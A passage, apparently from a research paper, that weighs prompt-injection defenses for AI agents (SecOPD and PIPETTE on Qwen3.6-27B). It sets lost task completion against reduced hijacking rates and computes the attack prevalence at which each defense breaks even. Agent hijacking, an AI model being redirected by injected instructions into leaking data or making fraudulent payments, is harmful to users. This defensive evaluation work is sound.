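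Whether a defense is worth the tasks it leaves unfinished depends on how much harm a hijacking does. On Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD lowers task completion by about 9 percentage points on clean tasks and 5 points under attack, but it lowers the hijacking rate under the stronger search by 40 points. If the harm from a hijacking equals the value of one completed task, SecOPD breaks even when about 21% of tasks contain such an attack. If the harm is 100 times as large, as it might be for a leaked tax return or a fraudulent payment, SecOPD breaks even at about 0.2%. PIPETTE breaks even at about 2% even under the first assumption, because it lowers clean-task completion so little.
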